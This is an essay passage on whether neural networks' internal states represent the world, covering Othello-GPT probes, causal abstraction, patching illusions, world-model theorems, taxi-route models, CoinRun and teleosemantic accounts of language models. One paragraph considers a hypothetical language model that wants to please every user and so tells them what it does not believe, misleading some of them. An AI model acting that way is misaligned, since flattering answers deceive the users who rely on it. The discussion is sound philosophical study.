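A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards, according to the summary in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

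The two sets of labels are easy to convert into each other. Write +1 for a black disc, for a disc that is "mine" and for black's turn, and −1 for their opposites. Then:

colour = owner × turn

A direction that separates "mine" from "yours" also separates black from white when it is black's turn. When it is white's turn, the same direction separates them the other way round. A linear probe uses one direction for every position, so it can't find the colours. A probe with a hidden layer can find them by combining the owner with the turn.

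*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison on the published network. Its linear probe was 74.5% accurate for colours and 98.6% accurate for owners. One could identify colours more accurately than the probe did by tracking where players had placed discs and ignoring every later change of colour. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for colour might reasonably have concluded that the network had no representation of the board.

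Both sets of labels came from the rules of Othello. Hazineh and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, call "mine" and "yours" the more natural choice because working out the legal moves requires only knowing which discs belong to whom. To label the training examples, researchers needed a program that could play through a list of moves and calculate the resulting board. A later probe tested for discs that the latest move had turned over, another property that nobody would think to test for without knowing the rules.

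Interventions can help choose between the labels "black" or "white" and "mine" or "yours". Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. On black's turn, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" is the same as changing it from white to black, so one such success fits both descriptions. But the same direction makes a disc black on black's turn and white on white's turn, while making it "mine" on both. Describing the direction as "mine" is simpler and covers all the cases, which is a good reason to prefer it.

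The network doesn't always use its representation of the board to choose a move. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, it often computes its next move before it has computed the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then.

Even so, interventions don't determine which square a direction represents. Reflecting an Othello board across its diagonal, which swaps A4 with D1, changes neither the starting position nor the rules. Suppose an analyst knows that the tokens stand for squares on an Othello board but has the mirror image of the correct key. Every list of moves is still a legal game, and the random games are as likely as before. Every probe and intervention would succeed exactly as it did for Nanda and colleagues, with each square replaced by its reflection. This interpretation is wrong only because the people who recorded the games used the square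 names differently.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Li and colleagues had a simple hypothesis about how Othello-GPT works: it calculates the board and then uses the board to find legal moves. Causal abstraction is a general way to test hypotheses of this kind. The hypothesis is an algorithm, or high-level model, made up of variables and rules for calculating each one from others. The network is the low-level model. A map, τ, translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The network implements the algorithm if matching interventions have matching effects:

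τ(result of intervention i on the network) = result of the matching intervention on the algorithm

So it shouldn't matter whether we change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change first and run the algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. Each problem contains two pairs of objects, for example two shapes and two faces. The answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "different" if only one pair matches. In an obvious algorithm, B₁ records whether the shapes match, B₂ records whether the faces match, and C records whether B₁ and B₂ agree.

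They also give a small network that solves the task. Its inputs are x₁ and x₂ for the shapes and x₃ and x₄ for the faces. We can write 1 for a diamond and 0 for a square, and 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. The first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so h₁ and h₂ are equal only if the shapes match, and h₃ and h₄ are equal only if the faces match. Later layers combine these results into an answer. The map τ therefore translates "h₁ = h₂" as "B₁ is true" and "h₃ = h₄" as "B₂ is true".

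Suppose the input is two diamonds, a frown and a smile. The shapes match and the faces don't, so the answer is "different". The four units have the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. We then patch h₁ and h₂ with 1 and 0, their values from a problem with a diamond and a square. The units are now 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the network answers "same". In the algorithm, the matching intervention sets B₁ to false. B₂ is already false, so B₁ and B₂ are equal and the algorithm also answers "same". If the network and the algorithm give the same answer under every such intervention, the network implements the algorithm.

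Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. When Geiger and others trained a network on the task, they found no groups of units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They did find the algorithm after rotating the activation space, which let them look at directions instead of single units. The definition therefore lets the analyst re-describe the activations before matching them to the algorithm, as long as the re-description belongs to a permitted class, such as rotations.

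### What the inputs already mean

In this account, h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the faces have the same expression. They have this content because of their place in the algorithm, between the faces and the answer, much as in functional role theories. But Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs already represent shapes and faces and that the output already represents an answer. They set aside how these acquire their content.

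The claim that the two units represent something about faces depends on an assumption about what the inputs represent. If x₃ and x₄ instead represented arrows that point up or down, the same units would represent whether the arrows point the same way, and every intervention would have the same result. Without any assumption about the inputs, the interventions establish only that the units register whether the third and fourth numbers are equal. That is a kind of content, and it doesn't depend on the environment. It is close to the mathematical function that Egan considers essential, but it isn't about faces.

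So the environment still matters, through what the network's inputs and outputs represent. If causes or history make x₃ represent a face, they also help make h₃ and h₄ represent a matching expression. An analyst likewise has to know what the inputs stand for before saying what the intermediate states stand for. The mirror-image reading of Othello-GPT shows the same dependence, since it changes only what the tokens stand for.

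Causal abstraction is still useful, because a large network may have millions of internal states but only a few kinds of input and output. If we know what the inputs and outputs represent, we can use interventions to work out the content of internal states that nobody could have guessed. However, a photograph's pixels could count as representing numbers, brightness or the scene in front of the camera, and our choice determines what content we assign to the internal states. We therefore can't use interventions to determine whether InceptionV1's dog head unit represents dogs or patterns of light.

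Error is a problem for a different reason. Suppose a trained network follows the three-step algorithm except that, for one particular diamond and square, it enters the state that normally means the shapes match, and so gives the wrong answer. We would like to say that the network misrepresents the two shapes. But a slightly more complicated algorithm, with this exception built into its first step, fits the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the state means "the shapes match, or they are this diamond and this square", so the state is correct.

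This is the disjunction problem again. Geiger and colleagues recognize that we can find an error here only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits less well. They suggest two possible reasons for this preference. A larger system might treat the answer as a mistake and correct it, or simpler algorithms might better predict what the network will do next. The first reason is close to Shea's view that feedback creates a standard of success. The second doesn't mention the environment, but relying on it goes beyond what the interventions show.

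### When too many explanations pass

Causal abstraction has a more basic difficulty if the analyst is free to re-describe the activations in any way. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can then be matched perfectly to any network. In Geiger and colleagues' summary, the conditions are roughly that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and has layers that lose almost no information.

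Sutter's team also tested this on the same-or-different task and on a task in which a language model has to work out who received something. Matched interventions nearly always had matching effects, even in networks with random weights. The maps also worked on examples the team hadn't used to find them. Most of the computation must therefore be in the map, as with the tape recorder that could hold any belief.

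One solution is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant properties linearly, and otherwise suggest weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. But in Othello-GPT, a linear restriction gives opposite results for "black" and "mine", so it helps only once someone has proposed the right property. It would also miss some real structure. For example, Csordás and colleagues found small networks that repeat a sequence of symbols by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a distance along that direction.

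Geiger and colleagues accept that every suitable network implements every suitable algorithm in a minimal sense, since the right interventions would let someone control the network as the algorithm predicts, but they deny that every such implementation is explanatory. They describe a circuit with one part for whether the shapes match and another for the final answer, but no part for whether the faces match. An analyst can work out whether the faces match by comparing the two parts. But to set "the shapes match" to false without changing whether the faces match, the analyst has to rewrite the rule the circuit uses to calculate its answer. It would be odd to explain the circuit's success by saying that it first compares the faces.

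This reply seems right, but it implies that interventions alone don't show whether a network really follows an algorithm or an analyst has imposed that algorithm on it.

Several explanations can pass intervention tests even without exotic maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow these to one. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more unit than an entirely different one.

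*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports something similar in real language models, where different groups of neurons could each be enough to produce the same answer. These alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, which suggests that the problem is less severe for some behaviours than for others. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

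A successful patch can also mislead us about which internal state carries the content. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that patching a direction can change the output in the expected way even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose a classifier has three units, with activations a₁, a₂ and a₃. Both a₁ and a₃ are 1 for dogs and −1 for other pictures, while a₂ is 0 for every picture. The network answers "dog" if 2a₂ + a₃ is greater than zero, so a₁ has no effect on the answer, and normally only a₃ makes a difference.

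Now take the direction halfway between the first two units, and patch it from a picture of a dog into a picture of a sofa:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | 2a₂ + a₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Dog |
| Sofa | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Not dog |
| Sofa after the patch | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Dog |

The patch adds 1 to each unit, which gives a₁ + a₂ the value it had for the dog, and the answer changes. The first unit carries information but doesn't affect the answer, so the change comes from the second unit, which normally carries no information. The result therefore makes it look as if the network uses this direction to represent dogs when it doesn't.

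Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations everyone would consider sensible, and that the illusions Makelov's team found in practice came from how the team trained and evaluated its method. Their reply is a good reason not to reject every direction that has parts like these. But in a case like the one in the table, the direction becomes active in a way it never does in normal operation, so the patch shows only what the network could respond to.

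### Predicting what happens with new inputs

Geiger and colleagues propose that a good match between a network and an algorithm should predict how the network will handle inputs that weren't used to find the match. If a child solves the task with faces and we say they represent sameness, we expect them to solve it with arrows too. If they can't, they represent at most the sameness of faces. Similarly, someone who has found how a language model computes whether a price falls within a range can check whether it uses the same method for prices in Turkish lira.

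This test is demanding and would exclude many artificial maps. It also requires a description of the environment, because someone has to decide which new inputs are examples of the same task. That decision matters most for inputs on which two candidates for a state's content differ.

Suppose researchers record the activation of InceptionV1's unit 4b:409 on a photograph of a beagle. When they patch it into the network's run on a photograph of a sofa, the label changes to "beagle". Patching in the unit's activation from a photograph of a toy beagle has the same effect. Both results show that the unit's activation makes the network more likely to choose a dog label. But the unit misrepresented the toy only if the network's task is to recognize dogs rather than things shaped like dogs, and no further patch would show which task it is.

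## Can behaviour alone support an attribution of content?

A network's behaviour in many different situations might show whether its task is to recognize dogs or dog-shaped things, even if patching can't. Interpretationists go further and hold that an analyst never has to look inside a system to find out what it believes and wants.

### Explaining actions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein set out this view for beliefs and desires. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. As with the coin counter's bets, a single action fits many combinations of belief and desire, so an interpreter has to make sense of many actions together.

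Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a bolder case for language models in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from ordinary descriptions of behaviour, such as "ChatGPT answered a question", and argue that answering implies knowing and that knowing implies believing. They reject arguments that start from low-level facts, such as the fact that the system only predicts words. They are right that describing a system at a low level doesn't rule out describing it in terms of beliefs. However, a sceptic will probably deny that ChatGPT "answers" questions in the sense that implies knowledge, so their argument depends heavily on how well they defend the ordinary descriptions.

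Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think producing text gives a language model enough ways to act, and cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. A version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as the first player after it had played the second. But they note that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers, whereas a system with stable beliefs and goals should behave more consistently.

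Suppose a model tells one user that a diet is safe and another that it is dangerous. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two explanations for this kind of inconsistency. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case both answers may be sincere. The other is that there is one agent with stable beliefs, which wants to please every user and often doesn't say what it believes, in which case it has misled at least one of them. The same words therefore support different attributions of belief, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider the behavioural evidence inconclusive.

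### Lookup tables

In 1981, Ned Block published the best-known objection to relying on behaviour. He imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. After each remark, the machine would find a listed conversation that began with everything said so far and print the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block argued that all the intelligence would belong to the programmers.

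Li and colleagues, who defined world models through probing, give the smaller example of a program that could perfectly predict the board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. The game's roughly 550,000 possible sequences of moves lead to only 5,478 positions, but the table has a separate entry for each sequence, and nothing in the program connects the entries that share a position. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, which is one reason their definition concerns a network's internals rather than its accuracy.

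An interpretationist could accept that the table has beliefs, or reply that no real system works like Block's machine. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words, which is far too many to store even if only a tiny fraction make sense. If a system of realistic size does well on enough new inputs, it must be doing more than looking up answers. This is a good reply, but it leaves open what else the system does.

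Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network first memorized its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it did well on the other sums too. This change in behaviour was enough to show that the network no longer relied on memory alone, but the team had to examine its internal computations to find out how it added. Those computations placed the numbers on a circle and did the addition there.

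### What choices between goals reveal

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise without internal representations of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can observe its choices can work out approximately how its environment behaves. This theorem seems to count against Brooks's view.

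The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state eventually or taking a certain action next. It can also offer a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent counts as general up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less,

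probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible probability of success

Here δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would.

Suppose a robot can beep, flash a light, and push a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes and then closes by itself. An analyst wants to discover this probability from the robot's choices. The analyst gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can beep, then push the door ten times and open it at most r times. Or it can flash its light, then push ten times and open the door more than r times. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so the best it can do is to start with whichever signal goes with the more likely result:

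| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Flash |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Flash |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Beep |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Beep |

If the robot chooses perfectly, it switches from flashing to beeping when r reaches 7. The analyst can infer from this that the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. If the goals require 100 pushes and the robot switches at 70, the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%. The analyst needs to see only the robot's first action for each goal.

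An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so its choices are less informative. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate P̂ is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, if δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.068. The same limit holds for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, if n is 901. So even an agent that often fails can yield accurate estimates if it can handle long enough goals. The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing these probabilities.

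The method was also tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

This result is much more informative than the good regulator theorem, which something as simple as a doorstop can satisfy. But it shows only that the agent's policy, the rule that determines its actions, contains enough information to work out the probabilities. An enormous table listing a good action for every goal and history would also contain that information. Richens and colleagues make clear that they haven't shown the agent uses a world model to plan.

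They call their procedure unsupervised because its only input is the agent's policy. But the policy takes a goal as input, and the analyst has to state that goal in terms of the environment's states. To ask about the door, the analyst must already know that there is a door, that it can be open or shut, and how to specify "open" in a goal the robot can follow. The procedure finds the transition probabilities between states that the analyst has already specified.

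The theorem also assumes that the agent does well in the real environment. Suppose someone oils the door after training, so that it now opens on 95% of pushes, but the robot still switches at 7. The robot no longer meets the assumption, and the procedure gives the wrong probability for the door. For such cases, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The procedure then recovers that model, true or false, so the analyst can say that the robot misrepresents the door. However, this version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which a sceptic about behavioural evidence would question.

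In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states and there is no time limit. After its first action, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, which will eventually produce the required number of trials. It only needs to know which result is more likely, and its first action reveals that. It can achieve the goal without knowing that it has.

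As Cifuentes points out, this changes if the goals concern the agent's observations. If every state looks the same, an agent can perfectly achieve goals about what it sees without knowing anything about doors. The theorem therefore supports attributing knowledge of hidden states to the agent only when the analyst has put those states into the agent's goals.

### The taxi and the map

Many networks succeed at one task, but the theorem requires much more than that. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts taxi routes well has learned a map of Manhattan. They trained transformers on rides written as an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". The most accurate network, trained on random walks through the streets, chose legal moves 99% of the time.

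The team reconstructed the map implied by the network's routes, starting with Manhattan's real intersections and adding streets to account for each route, using real streets whenever they could. The resulting map was incoherent and included streets that ran in physically impossible directions. The team also reconstructed a map from correct routes with errors added, to show that a network with the right map that made a few errors wouldn't have produced such an incoherent one. Forced detours made the network's routes much worse. The team concluded that the network was far from having recovered the real street map.

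Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network's internal activations and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They averaged the activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get one direction per intersection. At the best layer, these directions correctly identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections tested.

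The researchers then changed the position the network represented. With the taxi one move from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its actual intersection and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move away. In 200 such cases, the network chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time. It chose that move in 8% of cases when they used random intersections, and never when they changed nothing. They also added an intersection's direction and then gave the network a move. For 77% of streets, the direction that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection.

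According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network made illegal moves because it sometimes misrepresented the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their directions overlap. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and another can become stronger. The network may then output a move that is legal at the other intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. Training almost never included this situation. When the team strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of test rides with no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

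The illegal moves alone fit two explanations. The network could have had a false map and represented the taxi's position correctly, or had a good map and misrepresented the position. The 2024 reconstruction treated each illegal move as evidence of a false street, so it couldn't reveal a misrepresented position. The internal evidence strongly supports the second explanation. But Beckmann and colleagues still needed a description of the environment, because they used the real street map to determine the taxi's position when they calculated the directions.

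Their result doesn't extend to every network trained on taxi routes. In a network trained on the shortest routes instead of random walks, only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard. The original conclusion may therefore be right about networks of that kind.

Internal evidence also couldn't replace the test rides. A smaller network had a similarly accurate internal map but completed 96.7% of its rides without an illegal move, compared with 91.5% for the larger one. A good map doesn't guarantee that a network will use it reliably. Someone who had examined the larger network only on ordinary rides could easily have missed the situation in which it fails. Behavioural tests can show that a system's representations don't guide it reliably in a new situation, while internal tests can rule out one of several explanations for the failure.

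### Kepler or Newton?

Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' paths from geometric patterns. Isaac Newton later explained those paths by forces, using laws that also applied to other problems. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned something like either account.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried to distinguish them by testing how such a network learns new tasks. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different simulated solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

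In Newton's account, the state of a solar system consists of the bodies' masses and their relative positions and velocities. If the network had organized what it learned around this state, it should easily learn other quantities that depend on that state. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network further on 100 small datasets, each containing a different simple function of the state, and examined its predictions on new inputs. The network often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for very similar ones.

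In another test, they trained the network to predict the size of the gravitational force between each planet and its sun. According to Newton, this is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The team then used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the team instead trained a model directly on the true states, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

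The comparison seems somewhat unfair, because the other model received the planets' masses directly, while the network could learn little about them from positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, and noticing this problem requires some knowledge of how gravity works. However, three of the five formulas also leave out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions, so the network probably hadn't based its predictions on Newton's law.

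*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) takes the result to mean that gravitational forces do not emerge in the network's internal representations. The force test cannot establish this, because it measured the network's outputs after further training, not its activations. A network could represent a quantity for one task and fail to use it when learning another.

The team trained networks to predict legal moves in Othello, then trained them further on small datasets that gave every board a random label of 0 or 1. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained this way scored 0.70, while one that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves.

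These networks may represent more than the set of legal moves. Probes and interventions have found separate representations of the squares in a transformer that learned Othello in much the same way. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal moves had similar directions, but the network could still distinguish them. The Othello test is therefore good evidence about what a network relies on when it learns something new, but weaker evidence about what it represents while playing.

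These tests also require someone to propose what the environment's state consists of, such as Newton's masses and velocities or the squares of a board. A low score is evidence that the network doesn't represent that state, but it doesn't show what the network represents instead.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a computer-generated level to reach a coin. In a 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues described agents trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agents became good at reaching it. Their behaviour fitted both "get the coin" and "go right", and watching them play more such levels wouldn't have distinguished between the two. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but they often ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

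To choose this test, the researchers had to know that the game contained a coin, that reaching it earned the reward, and that they could move it without changing the rest of the level. An analyst with only the pixel values and a record of the agent's actions would have had little reason to move the coin's pixels.

The test counts against a simple desire for the coin, but several other attributions remain. Suppose an analyst went on to build reversed levels, in which the character starts on the right, the level ends on the left and the coin is in the middle:

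| What the analyst attributes to the agent | Coin moved to the middle | Level also reversed |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the coin and recognizes it | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
| It wants to go right | Runs on to the end | Stays at the start |
| It wants to reach the end of the level | Runs on to the end | Runs on to the end |
| It wants the coin but believes coins are always at the end | Runs on to the end | Runs on to the end |

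Reversing the level would distinguish "go right" from "reach the end", but it wouldn't rule out every alternative. It wouldn't distinguish a desire to reach the end from a desire for the coin combined with a false belief about where coins are. An agent with the false belief might turn back when it found no coin at the end, but it might also be unable to search.

Looking inside the network could help. If it had a state that tracked the expected position of the coin, and changing that state sent the character somewhere else, this would favour attributing the false belief. But the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the state might track both equally well, and the analyst would then still have to decide which of the two it represented.

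Rearranging the level cannot rule out every alternative interpretation of the agent's behaviour. The view in CoinRun follows the character, so running right always makes the scenery slide left across the screen. The agent might be trying to move the character or to make the scenery slide. To tell these goals apart, an analyst would have to change how the game draws the level, but an agent that had never seen such images might stop playing well.

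## Do text-trained models represent the world or only text?

The agent in CoinRun might be trying to move a character, or only to change the picture on its screen. Similarly, a language model might represent the world, or only text. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature that activates on passages about Paris. The feature could represent the city, the city's name, or a pattern in the surrounding words, since "Paris" often appears near "France", "Seine" and "Louvre".

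If a model's "Paris" feature is active for "the French capital" and for the city's name in Japanese, but not for Paris Hilton or Paris, Texas, it doesn't just represent the word "Paris". But "the French capital" also appears near "Seine" and "Louvre", so these tests don't show whether the feature represents the city or a pattern of words.

Cameras produced the photographs of dogs that InceptionV1 received, whereas people wrote the sentences about Paris that a language model receives. Those people noticed some things about the city, misunderstood others and wrote down a small part of what they believed. The city can affect the model only through what they wrote.

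### Form without reference

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, because text gives it only the form of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between that form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) retells Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the connection and starts answering one islander in place of the other. Its answers seem sensible, but it has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect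 them with the signal for "coconut".

Bender and Koller were asking whether the octopus understands English, which requires more than having an internal state that represents coconuts. But the thought experiment also raises doubt about whether the octopus has even that. If only direct contact with coconuts could make a state represent them, the octopus would have no such state.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied in 2024 that a language model's inputs are words that people have long used to refer to things, not bare strings of symbols. Someone today can refer to Napoleon without having met him, because their use of his name goes back through other speakers to people who had. If a model's use of "Paris" goes back in the same way to people who used the word for the city, then "Paris" in its output refers to the city. If ants happened to trace the same letters in sand, the letters would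 refer to nothing because they would lack this history.

This is a good reply about outputs, but extending it to internal states requires further argument. The word "Paris" has a history of use in a community, whereas nobody has used a direction in activation space to refer to anything. A photocopied sentence about Paris is still about Paris, but no part of the photocopier represents the city. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that models can inherit reference and makes the related point that a history of use doesn't explain what organization inside a model lets the inherited reference guide its behaviour.

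In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein make the stronger claim that activations themselves refer to things and have truth conditions. Defending that claim requires a theory that applies to internal states.

### Information and function

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the vectors inside a language model are about anything in the world, independently of what people read into them. They argue that to be about something in the world, a state must carry information about it through some chain of causes. The state must also have the function of carrying that information, because evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so. This theory is a form of teleosemantics.

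Coelho Mollo and Millière think the information is easy to find, because people's dealings with the world shape what they write. Even the order of words can reflect the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici". The chain from Paris to the model is indirect, but people rely on many indirect chains too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it. Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), agrees that learning through text is no obstacle here.

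Williams is more doubtful, because people often mention things that are absent, imaginary or long gone. The word "coconut" is therefore poor evidence that there is a coconut nearby. This is a good objection to treating an activation as a coconut detector, the way one might treat the frog's signal as a fly detector. The objection is weaker when the content is a lasting fact. People write that the Seine runs through Paris because it does, and they would presumably have written something else if it ran through Lyon.

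It is harder to show that a state has the function of carrying information about the world. Most of a language model's training is pretraining, which adjusts the weights to make the actual next token in a text more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and success at it depends only on text. They then look for ultimate functions, broader goals that the model achieves by predicting tokens.

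Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In one common method, people choose the better of two answers to the same question, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more probable and answers like the other less probable. Suppose people always choose the answer with more truth and fewer falsehoods. In their view, this selects internal states for tracking the facts that make answers true. The states can have this function even if the model sometimes makes mistakes.

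They argue more tentatively that pretraining could be enough in some areas. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that tracks the situation and works out the wording needs fewer parameters than one that memorizes every description. Training to predict text can therefore favour states that track what the text is about. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, which learned to track the board from lists of moves alone.

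However, the rules of Othello and the list of moves together determine the board completely, so a state that tracks the board tracks something anyone could calculate from the text. Paris is different, because no text determines where the Seine runs, and every book about the city could be wrong. Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that prediction can select for more than a record of which tokens occur together, but much weaker evidence that prediction can select for states about something beyond the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call games a special case, because games have fixed pieces and strict rules.

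They also suggest that a model could acquire functions while it runs, without any change to its weights. For example, a prompt might pair several colour words with the numbers that specify those colours on a screen, then ask for the numbers for "cyan". If the model works out the task from the examples, it may in effect adopt the temporary goal of matching colours, and the activations that serve this goal may acquire a function. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since it isn't clear that anything within a single run amounts to selection.

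### The same weights with different contents

Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory relies on a model's history, so they have to address models without one. They imagine an untrained model filled with random numbers that happen to match a trained model's weights exactly. The two models would answer every question alike, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that nothing inside the accidental copy represents anything, as many teleosemanticists say of Swampman. On their view, even brief training would start to give the copy representations.

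In a variation, a model is only pretrained but happens to end up with the same weights as one that was also fine-tuned. If pretraining gives some states content about the world, those states have it in both models, but states that get their content from fine-tuning have it only in the fine-tuned model.

If the Paris feature were one of these, it would represent the city in only one of the two models. No test of the models themselves would show which one, as with the two laboratories whose programs printed the same letters. A researcher would need a record of how the models were trained.

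### Does fine-tuning select for truth?

Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning could determine whether a language model represents the world, because fine-tuning isn't what made these models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem right to answer that whether a system performs impressively is a separate question from whether its states have content. A simple animal can have states that represent its surroundings, and a complicated machine could produce impressive text without any such states.

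A more serious difficulty is that fine-tuning may hardly affect the states in question. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, argues that fine-tuning controls a model's outputs without significantly changing its internal representations. The evidence is indirect. Earlier GPT models showed similar semantic abilities before developers used such methods.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this. In a later blog post on their paper, they say that states which help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because the information they carry matters to success. Similarly, a heart can keep its function without changing. But a state might also persist because nothing in fine-tuning disturbed it. One could test this by fine-tuning two copies of the same pretrained model, rewarding one for accurate answers about geography and the other only for politeness. If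 the Paris feature stayed the same in both, it would be hard to argue that the feature persisted because it helped with accuracy.

Even if fine-tuning does select the feature, we still have to ask what it selects the feature for. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that current language models have serious trouble meeting the selection-history requirement. It concludes that features in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's judgements of a model's answers.

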